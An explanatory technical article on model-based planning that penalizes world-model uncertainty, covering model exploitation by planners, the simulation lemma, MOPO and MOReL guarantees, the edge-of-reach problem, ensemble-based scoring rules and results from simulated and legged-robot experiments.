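# Planning That Penalizes World-Model Uncertainty to Keep Agents in Familiar States

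## How planning with a learned model goes wrong

Uncertainty-penalized planning chooses actions for a robot, vehicle or software agent using a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. Before the agent acts, a planner simulates many courses of action in the model and scores each by its predicted return, the total reward the model forecasts. The penalty lowers the score of any course that passes through states where the model's predictions are uncertain. Designers add it to keep the agent in *familiar states*, meaning states like those in the model's training data.

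*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea of a world model to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Planning with such a model goes wrong because every learned model makes some errors, and a search for the highest predicted return tends to find plans whose return the model overestimates.

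### One planning cycle

Most planners of this kind use *model-predictive control* (MPC), in which they plan a short sequence of actions, execute the first part, observe the result and plan again. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) describes a typical version.

1. An encoder network turns the current observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers, the latent state.
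2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random. The number of steps in each is the *planning horizon*.
3. The world model rolls each candidate forward. It predicts the latent state after the first action, takes that prediction as its input for the second action, and so on to the horizon.
4. The planner adds up the predicted rewards of each candidate, plus a learned estimate of the return beyond the horizon. It uses the scores to draw better candidates, and repeats this a few times.
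5. The agent executes only the first action of the resulting plan.
6. The agent observes where it has actually ended up, and the cycle starts again.

Only the latent state in step 1 comes from the real world. Each later state is predicted from the one before it, so a small early error can push the rest of the rollout into states unlike the training data, where the next error is larger. Replanning limits the damage because each cycle starts from a fresh observation, but every cycle uses the same model and repeats its systematic errors. Some planners use a goal image instead of a reward. They search for the candidate whose last predicted latent state is closest to the encoded goal.

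Planners differ mainly in how they search. Random shooting draws a set of action sequences once and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeats the draw and narrows it each time. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines a version that draws 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, fits a normal distribution to them and draws the next 300 from it. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 simulated sequences, it returns the distribution's mean as the plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the sampled sequences, with weights that rise exponentially with predicted return. A temperature setting controls how steeply the weights rise, and near zero the average is close to the top-scoring sequence. Gradient-based planning works on a single sequence. It computes how a small change in each action would affect the score, moves all the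 actions in the improving direction, and repeats. This takes far fewer rollouts, but it requires the model's gradients to be accurate as well as its predictions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A penalty meant to keep an agent in familiar states has to target *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited data or knowledge. Suppose a car is driving on snow, but its model was trained only on recordings from dry roads. The braking distance on snow may be predictable, but the model can't learn it from those recordings. Recordings from snowy roads would reduce this uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data does not remove. Suppose the car approaches a junction where another car is waiting, and in the recorded data such cars turn left half the time and right half the time. A model trained on ten times as many recordings would still predict an even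 split. If the penalty counts both kinds of uncertainty, the car will avoid the junction even though its model predicts the odds of each turn accurately.

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to use an *ensemble*, which is several models trained separately on the same task and used together. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which every member trains on the same data but starts from different random weights and receives the data in different small batches. The members make similar predictions on dry roads, where the data constrain them, but each extrapolates differently on snow, so the spread of their predictions, called *disagreement*, grows. There are several ways to turn that spread into one score for a plan, but all of them can fail because members trained on the same data can make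 the same mistake.

### Model exploitation as a selection effect

*Model exploitation* is the planner's tendency to choose plans whose return the model overestimates. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called it "planner overfitting", by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. Over the set of all policies that may change from one time step to the next, any model whose ranking differs from the true one is exploitable, except in the trivial case where all policies have equal value.

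This can happen even when the planner has no flaw and the model has no overall bias. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and each plan's predicted return is its true return plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is the one with the most favorable error. On average, the model overrates that plan by about 3.2 standard deviations, although its predictions are right on average across all the plans. With only 10 plans, the figure is about 1.5. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006.

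In that example the planner's over-optimism does no harm because all the plans are equally good. It lowers the real return when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others and those plans are also worse. Suppose the model predicts every familiar plan exactly, and each is worth 0. One candidate in ten leads into unfamiliar states and is worth −2, and the model's errors about these plans are again standard normal. An unfamiliar plan wins only if the model overrates it by more than 2, which happens to about one in 44 of them. With 10 candidates, one of them unfamiliar, the planner chooses an unfamiliar plan about 2% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, a hundred of them unfamiliar, it does so about 90% of the time, and its average real return falls from about −0.05 to −1.8. The larger search does worse only because it includes more unfamiliar plans that the model might overrate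 by enough to be chosen.

In real searches, trying more candidates turns up plans that really are better as well as plans that exploit model errors, and only experiments can show which effect is larger. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, separated the two effects by planning on the true simulator with a reward model learned from human preferences, so that the planner could exploit only errors in the reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they lowered MPPI's temperature to make the search harder. This reduced true return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, hard search against a reward model trained on 300 human comparisons left the drawer shut in all 20 runs.

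That last reward model had agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, so the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. Another reward model for the same task, trained on 500 synthetic labels, had 88% accuracy on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of 0.07 with true return. The check can miss this problem because held-out data come from the same source as the training data, while the planner generates its own candidates.

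The same mismatch occurs in learned dynamics models. Lutter and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of 500 recorded episodes per task and planned with CEM. The planner solved four of the five tasks, with returns only slightly below those it got with the true simulator. One of the four was catching a ball in a cup, and some plans for it had the ball pass through the top of the cup. The planner failed on the fifth task, a simulated humanoid, where its plans left the humanoid floating in midair. When they trained models for accuracy over longer rollouts, prediction error kept falling after planning performance had begun to drop.

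### Why fixed data prevents self-correction

An agent that can keep gathering data can correct its model by executing the overrated plan. The outcome is worse than predicted, and it joins the training data exactly where the model was wrong. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes this as the way model-based robot learning recovers from exploitation, and the planner of Hansen and colleagues trains in such a loop, alternating between acting and refitting the model. A little exploitation may even be useful to such an agent, since it shows where the model needs improvement.

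An agent limited to *offline data*, a fixed set of recorded experience, cannot correct its model's errors by acting and collecting new data. If the model overrates certain states, the error remains, and the planner favors those states whenever the agent comes near them. The only safeguards are those that designers build in beforehand, in how they train the model or how the planner scores plans.

### The problem in current latent world models

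Larger models with better image encoders have not made the problem go away. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied DINO-WM, a model that predicts in the feature space of a large pretrained image encoder. Its training task is to predict the next latent state from recorded states and actions. At test time the planner uses it for something else, a search over actions that nobody recorded. The authors measured the consequence as a gap:

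Δ = (real distance to the goal after executing the plan) − (distance predicted by the model)

On 50 unseen trajectories from PointMaze, a maze task, gradient-based planning reduced the predicted distance without a matching drop in the real distance, and the gap widened as optimization continued. CEM showed almost no gap. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that gradient steps may carry the plan smoothly into latent states outside the training data, where errors compound, or that the optimization surface may be so rough that the search gets stuck at poor solutions that look good in the model.

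They tried a remedy for each. In the first, they executed the gradient planner's plans in the simulator, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the results. This provides training data from the states the planner reaches, but it needs a simulator, so they ran it on only three tasks. In the second, adversarial retraining, they shifted recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the recorded next state from these shifted inputs. The table gives average scores over 50 trajectories per task, with replanning after every action.

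| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After retraining on planner's trajectories | After adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (success, %) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze (success, %) | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (success, %) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (success, %) | 42 | not run | 76 | 66 |
| Rope (shape match, 0–100) | 18 | not run | 39 | 39 |
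| Granular (shape match, 0–100) | 74 | not run | 79 | 80 |

With adversarial retraining, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on five tasks and came within two points of it on the sixth, in about a tenth of the planning time. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap. This casts some doubt on the assumption, which also underlies uncertainty penalties, that a model is reliable near its data and unreliable elsewhere. However, the test was limited to a single pass over 500 to 6,000 planned trajectories.

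CEM is not always immune. Tian and colleagues ran one search per problem, without replanning, and executed the planner's current plan after every round. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, CEM's success rate with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. CEM on PointMaze had no such failures, consistent with Agrawal and colleagues finding no gap on that task.

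Part of the trouble on Wall came from the data, because the planner was exploiting recorded positions that disagreed with the images. A bigger concern for any penalty on unfamiliarity is that the failing plans looked familiar. The model predicted that they would end in ordinary states, and the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example separated failing plans from working ones no better than chance.

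Other papers report milder exploitation. When CEM drew four times as many samples on a set of robot-arm tasks in *Search or Scoring?* (2026), successes went from 45 to 43 with one world model and from 27 to 34 with another, a gain that chance could explain. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it compared overestimated its return by a similar amount, with no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimizer to MPPI led to more exploitation than sampling did. The gradient-based planner in *Dream-MPC* (2026) showed only small differences between predicted and actual return on one balancing task, probably because it used a short horizon and replanned constantly. Exploitation is a common failure of planning with learned models, but its severity depends heavily on the task, the data and the length of the search.

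### Penalties at deployment and penalties in training

Retraining is one line of defence. Another is to restrict which plans the planner may consider, as *Back on Track* (2026) does by sampling close to the action that an existing policy would take. An uncertainty penalty leaves the model and the candidates alone and changes the score:

penalized score = predicted return − λ × (uncertainty along the plan)

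The *penalty weight* λ sets how much predicted return the planner gives up to avoid one unit of uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 candidates, subtracting 2 from the score of every unfamiliar plan would cut the chance of a bad choice from about 90% to about 0.3%. The penalty would also rule out an unfamiliar plan that really was slightly better than the rest.

A *deployment-time penalty* lowers the score at step 4 of the planning cycle, whenever the agent chooses an action. Much of the best-known work applies the penalty earlier. MOPO and MOReL, both described by Lutter and colleagues, subtract it from the reward while a policy trains inside the model. *COPlanner* (2023) penalizes uncertainty in the simulated experience used to train its policy, but rewards uncertainty when the agent explores the real environment.

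An operator can change λ in a planner between decisions, whereas a policy trained under a penalty must be retrained. The planner needs more computation at every step, since it must run the whole ensemble on every candidate while the agent waits, but this lets it weigh the model's uncertainty about the agent's actual situation. A trained policy will output an action even in a state that nobody foresaw, with no new check on how uncertain the model is there. Success with one kind of penalty is therefore only indirect evidence that the other will work. A weight that was large enough for training a policy may be too small for a planner that simulates thousands of new candidates at every step.

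## Why penalizing uncertainty should help

The argument for an uncertainty penalty starts from a bound on the difference between a plan's predicted and true returns. If this bound is known, subtracting it from the predicted return gives a score that the true expected return cannot fall below. Choosing the plan with the highest such score protects the agent from model exploitation. Two groups of researchers proved theorems based on this idea in 2020, for the training-time methods MOPO and MOReL. The inequalities in these theorems also apply to planners, because a fixed sequence of actions is a policy that ignores observations.

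### How one-step errors add up

The limit comes from the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the return of one policy in two environments whose transitions and rewards differ by a bounded amount. In planning, these are the real world and the learned model.

The lemma multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is the *discount factor*, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The lemma measures the error of a single prediction by its *total variation distance* from the truth, which is the amount of probability the model puts on the wrong next states. If a waiting car turns left half the time and the model predicts 51%, the distance is 0.01.

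When the reward function is known exactly, the lemma as stated by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, comes to

|predicted return − true return| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest total variation distance for any state and action. The denominator contains a square because the number of steps counts twice. At each step the model sends at most ε of the probability to wrong states, and a wrong state can cost at most everything the agent would still have earned, which is 1/(1 − γ). This can happen at every step, and the discounted number of steps is again 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason why some methods keep their rollouts in the model to fewer than ten steps.

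Suppose γ is 0.99 and the model's error is 0.01 at every step, which would be very good for a learned model. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the maximum return is 100. If the model predicts that maximum, the lemma guarantees only that the true return is at least 1.

Lobel and Parr showed that about half of this comes from a loose proof. The usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. They instead tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states, which keeps at least 99% of its value at each step. Their bound for the same example is about 50.

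Lobel and Parr also built a case that reaches this bound, so it cannot be lowered without further assumptions. In the model, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the real environment, the agent has a 0.01 probability at each step of slipping into a state with no reward and no exit. The model therefore overestimates the return by about 50.

The bound is much more useful over short horizons. For ten undiscounted steps with the same one-step error of 0.01, Lobel and Parr's formula gives a gap of at most 0.44 out of a possible 10. For 50 steps it gives 10.5 out of 50. The predicted return of a planner that looks ten steps ahead is therefore fairly reliable if its one-step error really is 0.01. The bound does not cover anything after the tenth step, and a planner that adds an estimate of later return reintroduces the long-run errors.

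Total variation distance is also a poor measure of error for some world models. Many latent models predict a single next state rather than a distribution, and the total variation distance between two single points is 1 unless they match exactly. Bounds for such models instead use the distance between the predicted and true states, and they hold only if the environment is smooth. For a fixed action sequence and γ = 0.99, the bound in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) requires the dynamics to enlarge small differences between states by less than about 1% per step, which isn't the case for a robot losing its balance.

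### Turning the bound into a penalty

The lemma above uses the largest error anywhere, so it does not distinguish plans through well-modeled states from plans through badly modeled ones. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) bases its penalty on an exact equation that uses this kind of average.

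To see where it comes from, imagine running a policy in the model for t steps and in the real world after that. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected return only through the model's error at that one step. Adding up these changes over all t gives

predicted return − true return = γ × discounted sum of [true value of the model's next state − true value of the real next state]

where each value is an expected one, and the sum follows the policy's path through the model. A planner can simulate that path, whereas it has no access to the path the agent would take in reality.

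The planner does not know the true values, but it can bound the bracket. Values lie in a limited range, so the bracket is at most a constant c times the distance between the predicted and real distributions. Now suppose that a function u(s,a) is at least as large as this distance for every state s and action a. With the penalty weight set to λ = γc, it follows that

true return ≥ discounted sum of [reward − λu(s,a)] along the path in the model

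The right-hand side is the penalized score, with the weight fixed by theory instead of by choice.

MOPO picks the policy with the highest penalized return. Write U(π) for the discounted total of u along the path of a policy π in the model. Yu and colleagues proved that, for every policy π,

true return of the chosen policy ≥ true return of π − 2λU(π)

The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers π's score by λU(π), and the model may already have underestimated π's return by as much as another λU(π).

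The theorem is most useful when π is the policy that recorded the data. The model trained on that policy's transitions, so its errors along the policy's path should be small, and the chosen policy should do at least about as well as the recorded behavior. The chosen policy should also match any better policy whose path stays where u is low. If the best policy runs through states where u is high, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

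However, the theorem protects the agent's return without keeping the agent near the data. The planner will leave familiar states whenever the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, as Yu and colleagues intended. In one experiment, they took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favor jumping. MOPO's policy reached states absent from the recordings and scored an average of 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward.

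### Why the theoretical weight is unusable

In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99. Yu and colleagues use constants that also allow for negative rewards, which doubles the penalty. Even without the doubling, a one-step error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from a plan's reward at each step, where the maximum reward is 1.

If the error were 0.01 everywhere, every plan would lose the same amount and the planner's choice would not change. But if one plan had an error of 0.01 per step and another had 0.02, the second would need 0.99 more reward at every step to be chosen, which is almost the whole range of possible rewards. A planner with this weight would minimize uncertainty and almost ignore its task, so a robot whose model is most accurate when nothing moves would stand still.

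The guarantee is also uninformative at these numbers. If a perfect policy earns 100 and has an error of 0.01 along its path, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen policy earns at least 100 − 198 = −98, but no policy can earn less than 0 anyway.

The weight is so large because the theory treats any probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome as though it could lose the agent all its future reward. In most tasks the agent can recover from most surprises, but the planner can't tell which ones without the true value function, which it does not have. Yu and colleagues therefore left λ for the user to set, and advised raising it if u underestimates the error and lowering it if u overestimates it. With a smaller λ, the penalized score is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The theory then supports subtracting a penalty that grows with the model's error, but does not provide a usable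 value for its size.

### Ending the episode instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a running penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's total variation error is guaranteed to be at most α, and unknown ones, where there is no such guarantee. The model works as usual for known pairs. An unknown pair sends the agent to an added state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

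The implementation trains four models and takes the largest distance between any two of their predictions. A state-action pair counts as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold the user sets.

The two methods score a plan with one uncertain step very differently. Suppose a ten-step plan earns 1 per step without discounting, and only its fourth step is uncertain. If λu is 2 at that step, MOPO's score is 10 − 2 = 8. If the step's uncertainty exceeds MOReL's threshold and κ is 1, the plan keeps its first four rewards and then loses 1 on each of the remaining six steps, scoring −2. Yu and colleagues saw an advantage in letting the agent take a few risky actions and return to familiar states. MOReL's rule makes more sense if the model can't reliably predict how the agent would get back.

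The penalty in HALT can also matter. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in the same way but gives zero reward afterwards, which deters the agent only if it expects a positive return from continuing. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, the agent would have an incentive to end the rollout early.

Kidambi and colleagues proved that the halting model can overrate a policy only through errors inside the known region and in the distribution of starting states. They also bounded how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. This shortfall depends on those errors and on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns span a range of 200. If the best policy first enters the unknown region after 100 steps, the agent may lose about 73 by avoiding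 it. If it first enters after 500 steps, the agent may lose about 1.3. In the worst case, no method limited to the same data can avoid a loss close to this size.

MOReL's guarantee has the same weakness as MOPO's. With an error of α = 0.01 inside the known region, it still allows the halting model to overrate a policy by 198 out of a possible 200. MOReL's reported scores averaged 64 over the twelve datasets of D4RL, compared with 37 for MOPO. D4RL is a benchmark for learning from recorded data, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. But the two methods also trained their policies with different algorithms, so the difference can't be attributed to halting alone.

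### Whether u really bounds the error

Everything so far assumes that u is never smaller than the model's error. If that holds for every state and action, the penalized score is a lower bound for every plan, including the one the search selects. Selection then doesn't make the planner over-optimistic, as it does without the penalty, however many candidates the planner tries.

A bound that holds almost everywhere is much weaker than one that holds everywhere. Suppose u is too low for 1% of the possible steps. A search for the highest penalized score among thousands of candidates tends to find those steps, so the planner exploits errors in u instead of errors in the model.

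For a small problem with a countable set of states, statisticians can derive a bound on the model's error from how often each action appears in the data. Neural networks have no such bound, especially where there are no data to check them against. Yu and colleagues assumed an ideal error estimator in their proofs but used a heuristic in their experiments, which they acknowledged has no theoretical guarantee. Each model in their ensemble predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest predicted spread.

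This heuristic measures the spread each model predicts, not the disagreement between models. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, since that spread describes the noise the model expects in the outcome. The heuristic could penalize the junction in the earlier driving example, but it could stay low on an unfamiliar road if every model confidently predicts the wrong thing. MOReL's disagreement score is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but the proofs don't show whether disagreement tracks error, which has to be tested empirically.

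One of MOPO's results shows that the guarantee may mean little in practice. The D4RL "medium-expert" data for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, mix recordings of an expert with those of a half-trained policy. Imitating the data scored 111.9. The same model-based method without a penalty scored 56.0, and MOPO scored 23.7, lower even than the 29.0 from imitating the half-trained policy's data alone. According to the theory, MOPO should have roughly matched or beaten the recorded behavior. The fault may lie in u, in the weight or in the training of the policy, but the scores do not show which.

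The proofs for both methods also assume a known reward function, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. Yu and colleagues noted that u could cover a learned reward if it bounded the error in both the reward and the next state. Without that bound on reward error, a planner can still exploit a faulty reward model like the one that left the drawer shut in Bakshi and Bose's experiments.

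### Whether low error means familiar

The second premise is that the model is accurate near its data and inaccurate elsewhere. The theorems support choosing paths where the model is accurate, but those paths keep the agent in familiar states only if this premise holds.

Low model error does not always coincide with familiarity. A model that has learned some physics may predict well in states that nobody recorded. Kidambi and colleagues count this as a strength, because their known region can include such states. A model may also predict a foot striking the ground poorly even if the data contain thousands of footfalls, and a penalty on error would then push the agent away from a familiar state. Both outcomes are fine for a designer who cares only about return, but they are a problem for one who wants familiar states for their own sake, for example because human operators have checked the system's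 behavior there.

A plan can also look familiar and still fail, as some of CEM's plans on Wall did. Suppose the model wrongly predicts, at one step, that a robot will pass through a wall into an ordinary room. The bound still holds if u is large at that step. If u is too small there, no later penalty will compensate, because the model may correctly predict everything that would happen if the robot were in the next room.

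### Whether the planner finds the best plan

MOPO's theorem assumes that the search finds the policy with the highest penalized return. Kidambi and colleagues allow for an imperfect search by adding the search's shortfall to their bound. They name MPC as one possible planner, although they trained a policy in their experiments.

A weak search does less damage than a bad u, because any plan it finds still has a true return at least as high as its penalized score, provided that u is a true bound. But the agent loses the guarantee about how its plan compares with other policies, including the one that recorded the data. Adding that policy's actions to the candidates would restore part of this guarantee with little extra computation.

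MPC also departs from the theory because it replans before finishing a plan, while the bound covers a plan that the agent carries out in full. Replanning usually does better than following the old plan, but a guarantee for each plan does not imply a guarantee for the agent's behavior over a whole episode.

### The edge-of-reach objection

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that penalties in training often work for a different reason than their designers gave. If model error were the whole problem, a perfect model would solve it, so Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which makes every penalty on model uncertainty zero, and changed nothing else. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, a leading penalized method, and RAVL, their proposed alternative.

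| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
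| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE's performance collapsed on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets, but mostly not on HalfCheetah. Any other method that relies only on a penalty for model uncertainty would behave the same way, since its penalty would be zero.

The cause is how these methods train their value function, which estimates the return from each state and action onward. They move each estimate toward the reward plus the estimate for the next state. To limit model errors, they train on short rollouts that start from recorded states. Some states can appear only at the end of such a rollout, whatever the policy does. Training uses the value estimates for these "edge-of-reach" states but never corrects them. The policy learns to reach the states whose estimates happen to be too high, and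 the overestimation spreads to other states.

In a simple two-dimensional task with ten-step rollouts, Sims and colleagues reproduced the collapse under the true dynamics. They then fixed it by supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states. RAVL approximates this fix by training several value functions and using the lowest estimate. Penalties on model uncertainty have a similar effect by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the model is also uncertain.

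The objection does not apply to a planner that scores plans only by the rewards within its horizon. Such a planner may be short-sighted, but it uses no value estimate that could be wrong. The objection partly applies to planners like that of Hansen and colleagues, which add a learned estimate of the return beyond the horizon. If plans end in states where the value function had no training, the search will favor plans whose final states the value function overestimates. A penalty on uncertainty in the dynamics does not help if the model predicts those states accurately. But the error should not compound as it does in training, unless the planner's inflated scores are used to train the value function. Sims and colleagues did not test planners, so all this is an inference from the mechanism.

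MOPO had a higher average score than its unpenalized counterpart on eleven of the twelve D4RL datasets. But if the penalty mainly repaired a defect in training, those gains are weak evidence that it would help a planner without that defect. Sims and colleagues accept that model error may matter more on other tasks, since models of the D4RL tasks are unusually accurate.

### A training-time test on real robots

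Legged robots provide a better test of whether model error itself is the problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies inside a learned model and ran them on the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They applied the penalty during training, as MOPO does, but let each imagined rollout run for 100 steps. Their world model has five prediction heads on a shared network, and the penalty is λ times the variance of the five mean predictions. In a test on ANYmal D, this variance rose along with the model's prediction error as the rollout grew longer.

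They tested three penalty weights on the robots. With λ = 0.2, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but the robots walked unstably and collided with things. With λ = 2.0, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ = 1.0, they walked well. These values depend on the units of reward and variance, so they can't be compared with the theoretical weight of 99.

The failure at λ = 0.2 in Li and colleagues' work looks like true model exploitation, because the imagined rewards were high while the real performance was poor. In the D4RL tasks that Sims and colleagues examined, by contrast, the model's rewards were no higher than the real ones, and only the value estimates had exploded. A larger penalty closed the gap that Li and colleagues found between imagined and real performance, which supports the original argument better than MOPO's benchmark scores do.

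Li and colleagues also varied the mix of simulated and real recordings on ANYmal D, keeping the total at one million steps. The normalized scores were 0.79 for the policy that collected the data and 0.88 for a policy trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator, without a world model.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
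| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The best mix beat both comparison policies, so the penalty did not limit the robot to the behavior in its data. But the mix with the most real data did far worse than the policy that had collected that data. This should not happen if the penalty bounds the model's error and the model is accurate along that policy's path. Li and colleagues attributed the drop to a lack of variety in the real recordings, which contained few falls or other failures and so gave the model little data on what leads to them.

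## Combining ensemble predictions into one cautious score

Since nobody can compute a true error bound u for a neural network, most designers use the disagreement among an ensemble of models instead. An ensemble of five models gives five predicted returns for each plan, which the planner must combine into one score to rank the plans. Combination rules that all seem cautious can rank the same plans differently, partly because of details that a formula for the score leaves out.

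### Averaging over the members

Many later methods build on PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planner that isn't cautious at all. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state, and so estimates the noise in the outcome.

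To score an action sequence, PETS starts 20 simulated copies of the agent, called particles, in the current state. It assigns each particle to a network and draws the particle's next state at random from that network's prediction. The sequence's score is its total reward over the horizon, averaged over all the particles. CEM uses these scores to search for the highest-scoring sequence.

This average is risk-neutral, so a plan gets the same score whether every member predicts 9 or half predict 18 and half predict 0. The published PETS algorithm subtracts nothing for disagreement, although *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) lists PETS among the methods that apply a penalty to the planner's objective.

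Averaging reduces model exploitation because a plan that only one member overrates gains little in the average score. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good plans, a single model overrated the winning plan by about 3.2 standard deviations. The average of five members with independent errors would overrate the winner by about 1.4 standard deviations, or about 2.5 if the members' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

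Averaging the members' predicted rewards can also penalize disagreement if the reward function is concave. Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance to a goal at position 10, and two members predict that the agent will end at 8 and at 12. Each predicts a reward of −4, so the plan's average score is −4. A planner that averaged the positions before computing the reward would score the plan at 0, because the average position is 10. A code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the predicted states first, then subtracts their variance as a separate penalty.

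### Three plans and six rules

Suppose five members predict the following returns for three plans.

| Plan | Predicted returns |
|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12, 12, 0 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 5 |

In the next table, Rᵢ is the return that member i predicts, R̄ is the mean of the five returns, and s is their standard deviation.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
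| Mean | R̄ | 9.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 | A |
| Mean minus λ standard deviations, λ = 1 | R̄ − λs | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.6 | C |
| Mean minus λ times the largest deviation, λ = 1 | R̄ − λ × max abs(Rᵢ − R̄) | 0 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Minimum | min Rᵢ | 0 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Average of the worst 40% (CVaR) | mean of the two lowest Rᵢ | 6 | 6 | 7 | C |
| Hard cut-off at s = 2 | R̄ if s ≤ 2, otherwise reject | rejected | 6.6 | 8.2 | C |

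A is the right choice if each member is equally likely to be correct and the designer cares only about the average outcome. The cautious rules all reject A because of one member's prediction, but they differ in how much return they give up for B's extra safety.

The usual *lower confidence bound* is the mean minus λ times the standard deviation. Changing λ is enough to reproduce all three choices in the table. The bound favors A if λ is below 0.44, C if λ is between 0.44 and 1.44, and B if λ is higher. Despite its name, the bound has no known confidence level. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses this formula with five models to choose edits to the rubrics that AI graders follow. It warns that the standard deviation measures disagreement among the models and is "not a calibrated confidence interval", so it tests each chosen edit on fresh data before accepting it.

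This rule can also reject a plan that every member predicts will do at least as well as the one chosen. Suppose a fourth plan, D, has predicted returns of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 12, each at least as high as the same member's prediction for B. The one high prediction raises D's standard deviation to 2, so D scores 6.0, below B's 6.1. Subtracting the largest deviation instead lowers D's score further, to 4. The minimum and the average of the worst two both rank D above B.

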